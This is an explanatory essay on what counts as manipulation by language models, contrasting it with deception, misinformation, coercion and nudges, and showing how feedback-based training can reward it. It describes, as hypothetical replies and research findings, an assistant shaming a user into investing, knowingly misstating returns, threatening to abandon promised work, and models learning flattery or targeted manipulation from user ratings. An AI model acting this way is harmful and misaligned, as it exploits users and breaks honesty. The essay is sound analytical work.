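# Manipulation by language models, and how it differs from deception and misinformation

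## Kinds of influence, and how a language model learns to talk

Manipulation is influence that exploits or bypasses a person's reasoning instead of giving them reasons to weigh. People manipulate one another with guilt, flattery, false urgency and carefully chosen facts, and philosophers still disagree about what these tactics have in common. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also manipulate people, even if their developers never wanted them to. These models learn to write from enormous quantities of human text, and people consult them about money, health and family. Checking their statements for accuracy can miss manipulation, because manipulation doesn't require a false statement.

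Definitions of persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion vary and overlap, in psychology as much as in AI safety research, according to *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI systems influence one another.

### Five replies to one question

A user has £20,000 in a savings account and asks an assistant whether to move it into a risky investment fund. The fund has returned an average of 6 per cent a year over the past ten years. Each reply below ends with the same advice, to move half of the money, so the replies differ only in how they try to influence the user.

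- Reply A sets out the fund's fees, its average return and the year in which it lost a third of its value. It then recommends moving half, on the ground that the user does not expect to need that half for ten years.
- Reply B gives the average return as 9 per cent. The figure is wrong, but the assistant gives it in good faith, from an old fact sheet.
- Reply C gives the same 9 per cent, and the assistant knows that the figure is wrong.
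- Reply D contains only true statements. The user has mentioned a richer brother, and the reply dwells on him: he is younger, he owns his house, he began investing at 25, and the user's entire savings would not buy his car.
- Reply E is a threat. Unless the user moves the money, the assistant will stop work on a tax return that it had agreed to finish by Friday.

"Good faith" and "knows" are words for describing people, and whether they fit a language model is a hard question that another section covers. Picturing a human adviser typing all five is enough to understand the definitions.

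Each of these replies is an attempt at influence, which is any change one party causes in another's beliefs, feelings, preferences or actions. The term is neutral. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a post in a series on online manipulation, gives the example of a passenger warning a driver about an obstacle in the road, which is influence that nobody would object to.

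Reply A is honest persuasion, which means influencing a person through true, relevant reasons that they can examine and reject. Many papers call this rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adds that it succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny. A user who could not bear to lose a third of the money will turn down the advice, and reply A has supplied the fact that justifies doing so. The word "honest" matters because Akbulut and some others use "persuasion" for every attempt to change a belief or an action, and count manipulation as a harmful form of it.

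Reply D is the clearest case of manipulation. The brother's house and car give the user no reason to think that the fund is a good investment, and mentioning them works by making the user feel ashamed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics that a man called Irving might try on a woman called Tonya after failing to persuade her with reasons. They include guilt trips, nagging, and making Tonya feel bad about herself while presenting Irving's preferred option as the way to feel better. Reply D closely matches the last of these tactics. Philosophers disagree about what the ten have in common, and rival accounts explain it in terms of bypassing reason, trickery or pressure. The working definition at the start of this section leans towards the accounts that stress reasoning.

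Deception is deliberately causing someone to believe something false, and reply C attempts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* points out that the dictionary defines "deceive" more loosely, as causing a false belief. By that definition, reply B deceives the user too. Some philosophers accept this, but many others hold that deception must be intentional, and use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent. The traditional definition also requires deception to succeed, so if the user looks up the return and finds 6 per cent, the adviser behind reply C has lied without deceiving anyone.

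Lying is only one way to deceive. An adviser who truthfully says that the fund rose 30 per cent last year, wanting the user to conclude that this is typical, is using a true statement to deceive, which philosophers call paltering. Reply D also uses a true statement, that the brother is richer, but it differs from paltering because the user need not come away with any false belief.

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. Replies B and C both contain it. Zeng and Brennen (2023), in *Misinformation*, describe one camp that uses the word only for honest mistakes, which would include reply B but not reply C, and another that uses it regardless of intent. They favour the second sense for most empirical work, since researchers can seldom establish what a source intended. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About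 Science* (2025) also treats disinformation, which people spread knowing it to be false, as a type of misinformation.

Coercion is influence by threat or by removing the person's acceptable options. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two baselines for this comparison, what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. If a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for some act, the proposal is an offer by the first baseline and a threat by the second. Reply E is a threat by both baselines, because the user both expected the finished tax return and had a claim to it. But the threat is fairly weak, since a user who can easily find help elsewhere still has an acceptable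 option, and some philosophers would call pressure of that strength manipulation.

None of the five replies is a nudge. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term for subtle, non-coercive changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open and aim at better choices. A surgeon who says an operation has a 90 per cent survival rate, rather than a 10 per cent fatality rate, is nudging the patient towards it. An investment app would also be nudging if it filled in "half" as the amount to transfer and let the user overwrite it. Philosophers have not agreed on which nudges manipulate.

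### From human text to a chat assistant

A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine what text it produces. Developers set the weights in stages, starting with pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts helped to write, describes this stage as one in which the model goes through billions or trillions of examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. When the examples are text, the model receives the beginning of a passage and predicts what comes next, and training lowers a measure of its error called the loss.

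The product is a base model, which can continue almost any text and has no fixed manner. Given the question about the fund, it might continue in the style of reply A, because its training data included careful newspaper columns on personal finance. It might equally produce reply D, because the data also included sales scripts and family quarrels. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that models trained on internet text seem to learn both persuasive and manipulative behaviour from it. In *Claude’s constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, the company says it describes Claude with words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" partly because a model trained on so much human writing will probably think in human concepts by default.

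Further training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model keeps learning from examples, but from a much smaller set that developers have chosen, such as several thousand replies like reply A. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply, a person or a program scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score is called the reward, and its source strongly affects what the model learns.

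Developers often train a language model using people's ratings of its replies. Paid annotators compare two replies to the same question and choose the better one, or users press a button under a reply they like. People can't rate every reply the model writes in training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings, and use its predictions as scores.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system that used ratings from both users and expert annotators. In the Meta AI chatbot, users could hold a finger on a reply and choose a "Love" reaction. The researchers trained a reward model to estimate the probability *p* that a reply would earn a Love, given up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message and the reply itself. The loss on each example was −log *p* if the user had given a Love and −log(1 − *p*) if not, which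 penalises confident errors most. The system also used a reward model for helpfulness, trained on expert annotators' choices between pairs of replies, and another that penalised harmful answers. The Love score was not enough on its own because it sometimes marked down appropriate refusals, which seldom earn a warm reaction from users.

Thumbs-up buttons have similar faults. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which improved chat models in live use, found that a model trained to predict users' thumbs-ups agreed well with the main reward model but was still unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to an early clarifying question, so the thumbs model favoured long replies over questions. They also gave one when exchanging thanks and good nights at the end of a conversation, and the score came to favour flattery. The developers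 used the thumbs model only as an additional score for ranking candidate replies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) raises the more serious possibility that a model may learn to manipulate the users whose approval it can win by harmful means, even if they are a very small share of all users.

Reinforcement learning can also work without ratings. For mathematics and programming, a computer can check whether the answer is right or the code runs and set the reward accordingly, without anyone assessing the wording. A developer could train a model on sales conversations the same way, with a reward of 1 if the user moves the money and 0 otherwise. Replies A and D would then get the same reward whenever both succeeded, and reply D would get a higher reward on average if shame persuaded more users than information did.

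After training, whoever runs the assistant can still steer it with a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. This doesn't change the model's weights. An investment firm might use the system prompt to tell the assistant to get customers to invest in the fund.

Akbulut and colleagues used system prompts in this way to test Google's Gemini 3 Pro on human participants. One prompt gave the model a covert goal and told it to use specific manipulative tactics. Another gave it a covert goal without mentioning such tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. Comparing the two shows how much of the manipulation depends on instructions to manipulate.

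A system prompt can also correct a fault left by training. Anthropic reported in 2026 that one of its new models had become worse in some respects at conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely fixed the problem in its chat product by changing the system prompt, while it worked on a training fix for later models. The change only protects people who use the model with that prompt, so it doesn't cover services that other businesses build on the same model with their own prompts.

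### What "not trained to manipulate" can mean

A developer whose model produces reply D may object that nobody trained it to manipulate, which can be true in one sense and false in another.

The people who build a language model may not want it to manipulate anyone, but we can infer very little from that about what the model will write. Carroll and colleagues study manipulation that arises without the designers' intention, and they add that designers remain responsible for the safety of what they build.

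It may instead mean that no demonstration, instruction or rating guideline asked for manipulation. A company that fine-tunes its model only on replies like A can truthfully say this of its fine-tuning. The claim is harder to apply to pre-training, because the network learned to predict guilt trips and sales scripts along with everything else, even though nobody included them as examples to follow.

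The most demanding version is that nothing in training rewarded manipulation. Carroll and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour raises the system's reward, or lowers its loss, during training. By that definition even pre-training creates a small incentive, because predicting manipulative passages well lowers the loss. They therefore warn against inferring incentives from the stated objective alone. If a model has learned manipulation by imitating the internet, the problem is in the data, so an investigator has to examine the whole training set-up.

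Suppose the company trains its assistant on users' thumbs-ups. It wants satisfied customers, and none of its examples resembles reply D. But some users who get reply D give it a thumbs-up, because they are stung by the comparison with the brother and relieved to have done something about it. The training has then rewarded manipulation, even though the company never intended it or gave an example of it. Now suppose the company instead rewards only accurate, balanced replies, and an investment firm then writes a sales target into the system prompt. If the model produces reply D, the company neither sought nor rewarded it in fine-tuning. The model learned how to manipulate in pre-training and does so here to meet the firm's target.

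Even a complete record of the rewards would not show how a particular model behaves. Carroll and colleagues note that a system may fail to act on an incentive because it had too little data or training, and that a system with random weights could in principle be as manipulative as any other, though the probability is tiny. To find out whether a model writes reply D, someone has to ask it the question about the fund many times, under different prompts, and read the replies.

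## What makes influence manipulative

Guilt trips, planted clues and months of nagging work in very different ways, but all can be called manipulation. Philosophers have proposed several explanations of what they share, each of which handles some cases well and others badly. Most keep the definition separate from the question of whether manipulation is wrong. Allen Wood, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that accusing someone of manipulation should mean pointing to some objective fact about what they did. If manipulation were defined as "wrongful influence", the accusation would only restate the disapproval.

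### Six test cases

The accounts are easiest to compare when they all face the same examples.

- A subliminal image: a cinema flashes an advert for cola on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and more of the audience buy cola. Real subliminal adverts almost certainly work far less well than this.
- An open guilt trip: Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he keeps telling her that both her parents will be "sick with fear" while she is away. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should. She cancels. The example comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill.
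- Nagging: a teenager asks for a new phone every day until a parent gives in.
- Iago's hints: in Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago poses as Othello's friend, hints that Othello's wife is unfaithful, and plants her handkerchief as evidence.
- An apt warning: a cigarette packet carries a frightening photograph of a diseased lung. Smokers already know the risk, and the fear is in proportion to it.
- A default setting: an employer enrols new staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out. The contract says so and opting out takes one short form, but most people never think about it.

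Most people would call the image, the guilt trip, the nagging and the hints manipulative. The warning does not seem manipulative, and people disagree about defaults.

### Getting round a person's reasoning

Many writers say that manipulation bypasses reason, though they don't always mean this as a definition. Read strictly, it means that manipulative influence produces behaviour without any input from deliberation. The subliminal image fits, because a cinema-goer who hasn't noticed the advert can't weigh it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that none of the ten tactics Irving might use on Tonya bypasses her deliberation so completely. Neither does the guilt trip or Iago's manipulation, since Janice has all weekend to think about her trip and Othello reasons obsessively about his evidence. Yet on the strict reading, the pension default would count as manipulation of every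 employee who joined without thinking.

A looser reading covers any influence that brings something non-rational into a person's deliberation. Joseph Raz writes in this spirit that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". On this reading, guilt trips and nagging are manipulative, but so are cigarette warnings, which give smokers no new information and work through fear. Wearing a good suit to an interview is also manipulative, since one day's clothes are very weak evidence of what the applicant is normally like.

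One response is to accept that emotions can be rational. A smoker's fear of lung cancer then counts as a rational response to the danger, and a warning that provokes it doesn't count as manipulative. But this requires a way to tell rational emotional appeals from irrational ones, which the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to provide.

Massimo Renzo drops the word "bypass" and argues that a manipulator turns the target's ability to respond to reasons against her, so that she does something she lacks good reason to do, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. This describes Iago well, since his scheme would fail if Othello did not think about the handkerchief. But it is hard to say which reasons matter. If Mike's fear is real, Janice's guilt may help her respond to what she owes her parents while making her worse at judging what is good for her.

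### Trickery and pressure

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires, emotions or attention fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things a person has reason to want, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters to the choice. Lying is therefore just one form of manipulation, the kind that targets beliefs.

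Iago is the best case for this account. He gives Othello false beliefs, but also unwarranted suspicion and a jealousy far out of proportion to the evidence. The account also explains why the cigarette warning isn't manipulative even though it works through fear. The fear fits the danger, so the smoker isn't making a mistake in feeling it.

Whether influence counts as manipulative can depend on who decides what counts as falling short. In Noggle's 1996 account, the influencer decides, so a manipulator must be trying to induce a state that he himself regards as faulty. Mike sincerely thinks that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty, so by this standard he has not manipulated her. Barnhill keeps most of Noggle's account but instead requires that the target really does fall short of the ideals, in a way that is typically not in the target's interest. By her standard, Mike has manipulated Janice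 if the guilt is excessive. Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, objects to the mention of self-interest, because a salesman can manipulate someone into buying a car that the buyer ends up enjoying.

Nagging is harder for any version of the trickery account to explain, because the parent knows exactly what the teenager wants and need not form any false belief or unsuitable emotion. Even the subliminal image becomes an uncertain case, since a thirsty person has a good reason to want a drink.

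Other philosophers explain cases like nagging as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best option, but takes it to stay on good terms. There seems to be a scale of increasing pressure from giving reasons to using force, and these writers place manipulation in the middle.

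Manipulation does not require pressure, since Iago manipulates Othello without threatening to penalize him for disbelief. Most writers who discuss pressure accept this and claim only that it is one way of manipulating people. Even that claim may need qualifying, because some pressure is not manipulative. A library fine puts mild pressure on borrowers to return their books, and nobody calls it manipulation. According to Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation*, much of the vast grey area between persuasion and coercion is not manipulation, so placing an influence there tells us little about whether it is manipulative. Joel Rudinow, in one of the earliest analyses, offered a narrower condition, that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. A library fine does not meet this condition, but a teenager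 does when they keep pressing a parent who they know always gives in after a few days.

The obvious fix is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This sorts most of the examples correctly but doesn't explain why one concept covers two such different things. In 2025 Noggle proposed an answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Mistake Account. On this account, all manipulation works by getting the target to make a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, while pressure produces weakness of will, in which people act against their own better judgement. The parent who thinks the phone is a bad idea and buys it anyway has made this second kind of mistake. But another parent might calmly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. That parent has given in to nagging without weakness of will, and it is unclear what the mistake was.

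### Influence the target cannot see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that hiddenness makes influence manipulative. They define manipulation as imposing a covert influence on another person's decision-making. Either the target is unaware of the influence, or the influencer has undermined the ordinary assumptions that would have let the target notice it.

They reach this view by comparing manipulation with persuasion and coercion. Someone who hears an argument or faces a gun knows what the other person is trying to do, and can explain afterwards why they acted as they did. They say that a coerced person feels used, while someone who discovers a hidden influence feels played, because a decision that felt like their own was partly somebody else's work.

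Two examples about martinis show how Susser and colleagues' account differs from Noggle's. In one, you love martinis but ought not to drink, and your friends parade the finest ones in front of you. This is manipulation by Noggle's definition, because your friends are trying to give you a desire you shouldn't have. Susser and colleagues disagree, because you can see what your friends are doing and take it into account. In the other, you plan an evening of drinking even though you admit it's a bad idea. Knowing that you worry about your weight, your friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you stay sober. Your friends have improved your decision, but you would feel manipulated if you found out why they had posted the articles.

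Strictly, the only condition they place on the influence itself is that it be hidden. They also think that the hiding must be intentional and that the attempt must succeed. Hidden influence usually works by exploiting a weakness, such as a bias or an insecurity, and is more effective when tailored to one person. Their companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), makes exploiting weaknesses part of its definition of online manipulation.

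Susser and colleagues apply this account to Facebook and Uber. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about identifying moments when teenagers felt stressed, useless or a failure. Susser and colleagues argue that targeting adverts at those moments would clearly be manipulative, because few of the teenagers would know why they were seeing a particular advert just then. Facebook denied offering such targeting. Uber lined up a driver's next ride before the current one had ended, which made it harder to stop work. Drivers could see this happening, so the practice was not clearly manipulative, though it might be objectionable for other reasons.

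Sunstein doubts that anyone can say precisely what has to be out in the open. Must a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets also explain the psychology that makes them effective? Susser and colleagues answer that people can rely on reasonable assumptions. Anyone who sees a picture of a diseased lung can guess that health officials are using fear and disgust to discourage smoking. If alcohol companies had bribed the officials to drive smokers towards drink, the same picture would be a hidden influence. With the pension default, staff can likewise guess that the employer wants them to save, but they could not guess that it had chosen the scheme for a secret commission.

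### The trouble with an open guilt trip

Janice knows that Mike wants her to cancel and that he is using her parents' fear to persuade her. Guilt trips like this are a familiar example of manipulation, but this one would not count if manipulation had to be hidden.

Susser and colleagues accept the consequence and describe the case in one of two other ways. In their view, if Janice could not resist, Mike coerced her. If she could have resisted but didn't, she acted on a bad reason, and the decision was still her own.

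Calling it coercion is implausible, because by their own definition coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option, and Janice could still have gone to New York and had an awkward phone call with her parents. The alternative, calling it a bad reason, has some force, because "we will be terribly worried" is something a daughter might properly take into account, and Janice can examine it and reject it. But this doesn't explain why Mike repeats himself all weekend, which may make Janice feel much guiltier without making the reason any stronger.

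A defender could instead look for something hidden in the case. Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators always disguise their intentions, while Gregory Whitfield requires only that they could plausibly deny them. These accounts fit Iago, whose scheme depends on seeming to be a friend. They don't fit Janice well, since she may know what her father is doing and cancel anyway. They also don't fit a nagging teenager, whose intention is obvious.

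Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, adds the example of Zaire, who works in online marketing and is an expert in targeted adverts. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products, and she knows why. She has no plans for children and tries to ignore the adverts, but she begins to doubt her decision. Given her expertise, it is hard to claim that she doesn't understand how the adverts influence her.

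Klenk also has an argument that doesn't depend on intuitions about such stories. Suppose a car salesman tries to exploit a buyer's pride by asking what colleagues would think of the car, and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation must be successfully hidden, no manipulation took place. Whether the salesman manipulated the buyer then depends on how alert the buyer was, or even on a lucky guess. Klenk thinks this requirement wrongly suggests that victims share the blame for failing to notice, and that it encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

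The hiddenness account can accommodate the salesman case. Susser and colleagues separate manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. They can condemn the sales pitch as a manipulative practice whether or not this buyer fell for it. This distinction doesn't help with Mike's case, because his strategy was never hidden. Defenders of the account therefore have to say that ordinary speakers misuse the word when they call open guilt trips manipulative. But hiddenness does clearly separate manipulation from coercion, which is hard to do with theories based on degrees of pressure.

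### Not caring whether the target sees reasons

Klenk puts the defining feature in the influencer's attitude to reasons. A person M acts manipulatively towards a person S if and only if two things are true:

(a) M wants S to do, think or feel something, *b*, and uses a method *m* to bring it about; and

(b) M disregards whether *m* reveals to S any reasons that S may have for *b*.

Condition (b) is about the choice of method. Someone may care deeply about whether S has good reasons and still not care whether the method shows them. Klenk's examples are parents who get a small child to do something by whatever means will work, and officials who design defaults because defaults are effective. For Klenk, both are manipulating even if they have the other person's interests at heart. The pension default is therefore manipulative if the employer chose it only because it raises enrolment. Mike is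 also manipulating, since he picks his words for the guilt they will cause.

Neither condition requires M to plan to manipulate S, or to intend to deceive, hide anything, exploit a weakness or cause harm. M needs only an ordinary aim, such as selling a phone or filling a pension scheme, and a lack of concern about whether the method helps S to see reasons. M may be unaware of this lack of concern. Klenk's example is a push notification in the meditation app Headspace. The notification is manipulative if the designers would have chosen it even if it had shown users no reason to meditate, because all they wanted was for people to use the app more. This is true even if nobody at the company ever thought of it in those terms.

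Other philosophers had already argued for weaker requirements on intention. Marcia Baron holds that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about the means, and may be unaware of having that aim. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and this seems manipulative even though Joan does not consciously want them to feel that way. According to Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age*, generative AI increases the risk that people who mean no harm will unwittingly manipulate others. Whether software itself can have an aim, as condition (a) requires, is a separate question.

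Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* now uses the term "indifference" because "careless" was misleading. Iago carefully plans what Othello will believe, but he doesn't care whether Othello has reason to believe it.

A great deal of influence counts as manipulation under Klenk's account. Klenk accepts that very many sales would qualify, since sellers seldom aim to reveal a buyer's reasons, and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. That reply is consistent, but it drops the criticism that the word normally implies. The financial adviser who typed reply A, the honest one with the fees and the bad year, could also qualify. Suppose the adviser chose it only because honest replies happened to sell best that month, and would have used shame if shame had sold better. The client received true, relevant reasons and could examine them freely, yet by Klenk's definition the adviser acted manipulatively.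 Klenk can soften this result because he defines manipulative action and leaves open what it takes for someone to have been manipulated.

### Too little room for reflection

Sunstein considers an effort to influence someone's choices manipulative insofar as it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation". This makes manipulation a matter of degree. Subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative, a sign warning of deer on the road clearly is not, and a website that steers customers towards the most expensive products is somewhere in between.

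Without the word "sufficiently," Sunstein's definition would make a manipulator of a friend who described a plan in a cheerful voice. The word also lets him draw fine distinctions. Suppose officials announce that failing to do something will triple people's risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The statement is true, but Sunstein thinks it mildly manipulative, because the officials chose the version that frightens people over the one that would help them judge the risk. He is more critical of banks that urged customers not to "lose" their overdraft protection, an expensive service that customers had to opt in to. People dislike losing things more than they like gaining them, and the banks exploited this at their customers' expense.

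Sunstein does not usually count defaults as manipulation. Automatic enrolment keeps some people in a pension scheme through inertia, but requiring staff to sign up would keep some out for the same reason. Since there has to be some default, he sees no manipulation in choosing one openly, particularly if people can easily refuse it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to be wary of arguing that influence is acceptable because some influence is inevitable. Passengers on a crowded underground train are bound to bump into one another, but that does not entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out through the closing doors. Sunstein's case therefore depends mostly on the default being open and easy to refuse.

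Susser and colleagues object that "sufficiently" brings in a value judgement. Most people think police are justified in tricking a kidnapper to save a hostage. If the trick is justified, the police apparently engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as they should have, so by Sunstein's definition they did not manipulate him. But Sunstein had already addressed this in a note to his 2015 draft. He wrote that "sufficiently" refers to how much reflection takes place, not to whether the influence is justified, so the police manipulate the kidnapper and are right to do it. This answers the objection but leaves open how much reflection is enough in an ordinary case, such as a smoker looking at a photograph of a lung.

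Sunstein acknowledges another gap, which concerns choices that don't require reflection. People are properly drawn to some foods, and to some other people, without deliberating. Someone who used vivid pictures to put you off a favourite dish might be manipulating you, even though your liking for it never depended on reflection. Klenk raises the converse objection that many influences are not meant to engage reflection and are still not manipulative.

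### A list with no common core

After so many counterexamples, some philosophers have concluded that manipulation cannot be defined. Felicia Ackerman connects it with features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethical conduct and playing on non-rational impulses. She argues that no feature on her list is necessary or sufficient for an act to be manipulative.

Shlomo Cohen developed the idea in a 2025 book. He thinks that seeing an act as manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a machine, and that several features affect how apt this comparison is. The influencer may intend to operate the person this way, intrude into the person's mind, exploit psychological weaknesses or conceal what is happening. The effects may be unwelcome to the target, and the influence may differ from what people expect in the situation. Iago's scheme has all of these features. The teenager's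 nagging exploits a weakness and has an unwelcome result, but it is open and would not surprise any parent. An announced pension default has very few of the features.

This view would explain why the disagreement persists, because people who focus on different features will judge the same act differently. It is much less useful for deciding borderline cases, since Cohen holds that no sharp boundary exists. Barnhill suggests that in practice we can often skip the definition, name the feature that prompted the complaint, and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation*, proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation and holds that an approximate definition is enough for that purpose.

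### How the accounts judge the six cases

Where a philosopher has not discussed a case, the table applies the definition as it stands.

| Account | Subliminal image | Open guilt trip | Nagging | Iago's hints | Apt warning | Default setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing, strict reading | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes, for staff who never think about it |
| Bypassing, loose reading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if inertia decides |
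| Trickery, Noggle | Only if it creates a faulty desire | No, as Mike thinks the guilt fitting | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pressure | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hiddenness, Susser and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Only if its purpose is hidden |
| Carelessness, Klenk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends why officials chose it | Yes, if chosen only because it works |
| Too little reflection, Sunstein | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes | Borderline | No, if open and easy to refuse |
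| List of features, Cohen | Strong case | Middling | Middling | Strongest case | Weak | Weak |

Klenk's and Sunstein's definitions come closest to ordinary judgement, since they can cover the image, the guilt trip, the nagging and Iago without automatically classing the warning as manipulative. However, applying either definition requires finding out a good deal about each case. The working definition of manipulation as influence that exploits or bypasses a person's reasoning covers a similar range. Nagging fits it least well, because a parent can give in while fully aware of what the child is doing.

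The choice of account also determines what evidence would settle an accusation. Suppose a customer complains that a shopping app manipulated her into buying an expensive subscription. Under Susser and colleagues' account, an investigator has to establish what the customer could have known about the app's methods. Under Noggle's, the investigator has to establish whether the designers were trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable feeling. Under Sunstein's, the investigator has to find out how far the app let her think the purchase over. Under Klenk's, the investigator needs the company's records to see why it chose that design over the alternatives.

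## Whether a system without clear intentions can manipulate

Philosophers wrote most of these accounts with people in mind, and people have intentions. Language models may not, which gives developers an argument in their models' defence:

1. Manipulation requires intent.
2. Language models have no intent.
3. So language models cannot manipulate anyone, and only the people behind them can.

The premises do not quite support the last clause. The company that trained its assistant on users' thumbs-ups ended up with reply D, the one about the richer brother, but nobody there meant to shame customers into investing. If manipulation requires intent, the company did not manipulate them either, and a user could move £10,000 out of shame without anyone having manipulated them. Anyone who finds this hard to believe has to reject one of the premises.

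### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Philosophers disagree about the first premise. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think manipulators must hide their influence on purpose, whereas Baron requires only that they have an aim and are reckless about the means. But even Baron's condition describes a state of mind, so a defender of the argument can accept it and still say that software has no aims.

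Requiring intent in a definition of manipulation is useful because it rules out accidental influence. If a colleague happens to mention your brother's house and this prompts you to invest, the colleague has influenced you without manipulating you. A Cardiff University post on manipulation without intention argues that a system's function can rule out accidents too. YouTube's recommender system chooses videos to maximise engagement. If it keeps someone watching until two in the morning, that is not an accident, even if no engineer meant that person to lose sleep. The recommender "wants" people to keep watching only in a metaphorical sense, but the metaphor reflects what the system optimises for.

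Biologists take a similar approach to animal signals. Suppose a bird gives the alarm call for a hawk when there is no hawk, and eats the food that the other birds leave behind. A biologist can call the signal deceptive without knowing what the caller believes, because the other birds react as if there were a hawk and the caller gains from it. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) adopts this idea of functional deception for AI, because it is hard to establish whether an AI system intends anything.

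Carroll and colleagues give a reason to keep intent in the definition of manipulation. During reinforcement learning, a system might by chance try something covert, harmful and well rewarded. If the definition ignored intent, that single trial would count as manipulation, even if the system never did it again. Someone who prefers to talk about functions could reply that a chance action has no function until the reward has made the system more likely to repeat it.

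### A definition that leaves intent out

Kenton and colleagues also define manipulation without mentioning intent. By their definition, a language model's communication is manipulative if a person registers something from the model and then responds in a way that

(a) benefits the model; and

(b) has at least one of three causes: something has bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person has adopted a faulty mental state, or the person is under pressure because the model will penalize them for refusing.

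The three causes in (b) are the bypassing, trickery and pressure accounts, joined by "or" so that the definition can be used without choosing between them. Condition (a) serves the purpose that intent serves in other definitions. A benefit can be a higher reward, a lower loss, or progress towards a goal that researchers infer from the model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Kenton and colleagues include this condition to separate manipulation from error. Errors have too many causes for developers to eliminate them all, but developers have some control over what benefits a model.

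Suppose the developer rewards the model whenever a user moves money into the fund. Reply D is then manipulative if the user moves the money out of shame, but not if the user just closes the chat, because the definition requires a response. Reply E, the threat about the tax return, counts as manipulation if it works, so the definition does not separate manipulation from coercion. Reply B can also count, even though it misstates the fund's return in good faith, because the user still acquires a false belief and the model still gets its reward.

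Condition (a) is harder to apply when training never rewarded the behaviour. In the earlier example where an investment firm wrote a sales target into the system prompt, the developer had rewarded only balanced replies. If "benefit" means reward in training, reply D brought the model no benefit and was just an error. Carroll and colleagues' warning about relying on the objective alone applies here. Defining "benefit" by an inferred goal might solve this problem, but somebody would then have to infer the goal.

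Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition is very broad. It can cover a sad story, a joke that works by briefly planting a false belief, and frightening pictures on cigarette packets. They suggest that entertainment might be exempt if the model makes clear that it is entertainment. Otherwise they accept the breadth, since they are concerned with safety and would rather know about all such influence, even when it helps people. They leave open whether any of it is wrong.

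### Incentives, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues break manipulation into four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. In an early version of their abstract, they defined manipulation using every axis except harm. A system was manipulative if it "acts as if" it had an incentive to change people and was following that incentive intentionally and covertly. The published abstract no longer proposes a definition, but it keeps the warning that, without a consensus definition and reliable measurements, we cannot rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people.

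Incentives help explain why a system would learn to manipulate. They tend to be stronger when the system has more power over people and more time to use it. A recommender cannot get someone addicted with a single video, but one that optimises over many sessions might. Researchers can look for an incentive by drawing a causal diagram of the training set-up and checking whether the system can raise its reward by changing the user. It is hard to decide what belongs in the diagram, because a person's preferences and beliefs may not be cleanly separable, and the system may represent the world in terms that match neither. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that had applied these diagrams to language models. Even a correct diagram shows only that manipulation would raise the system's reward, not whether the system manipulates.

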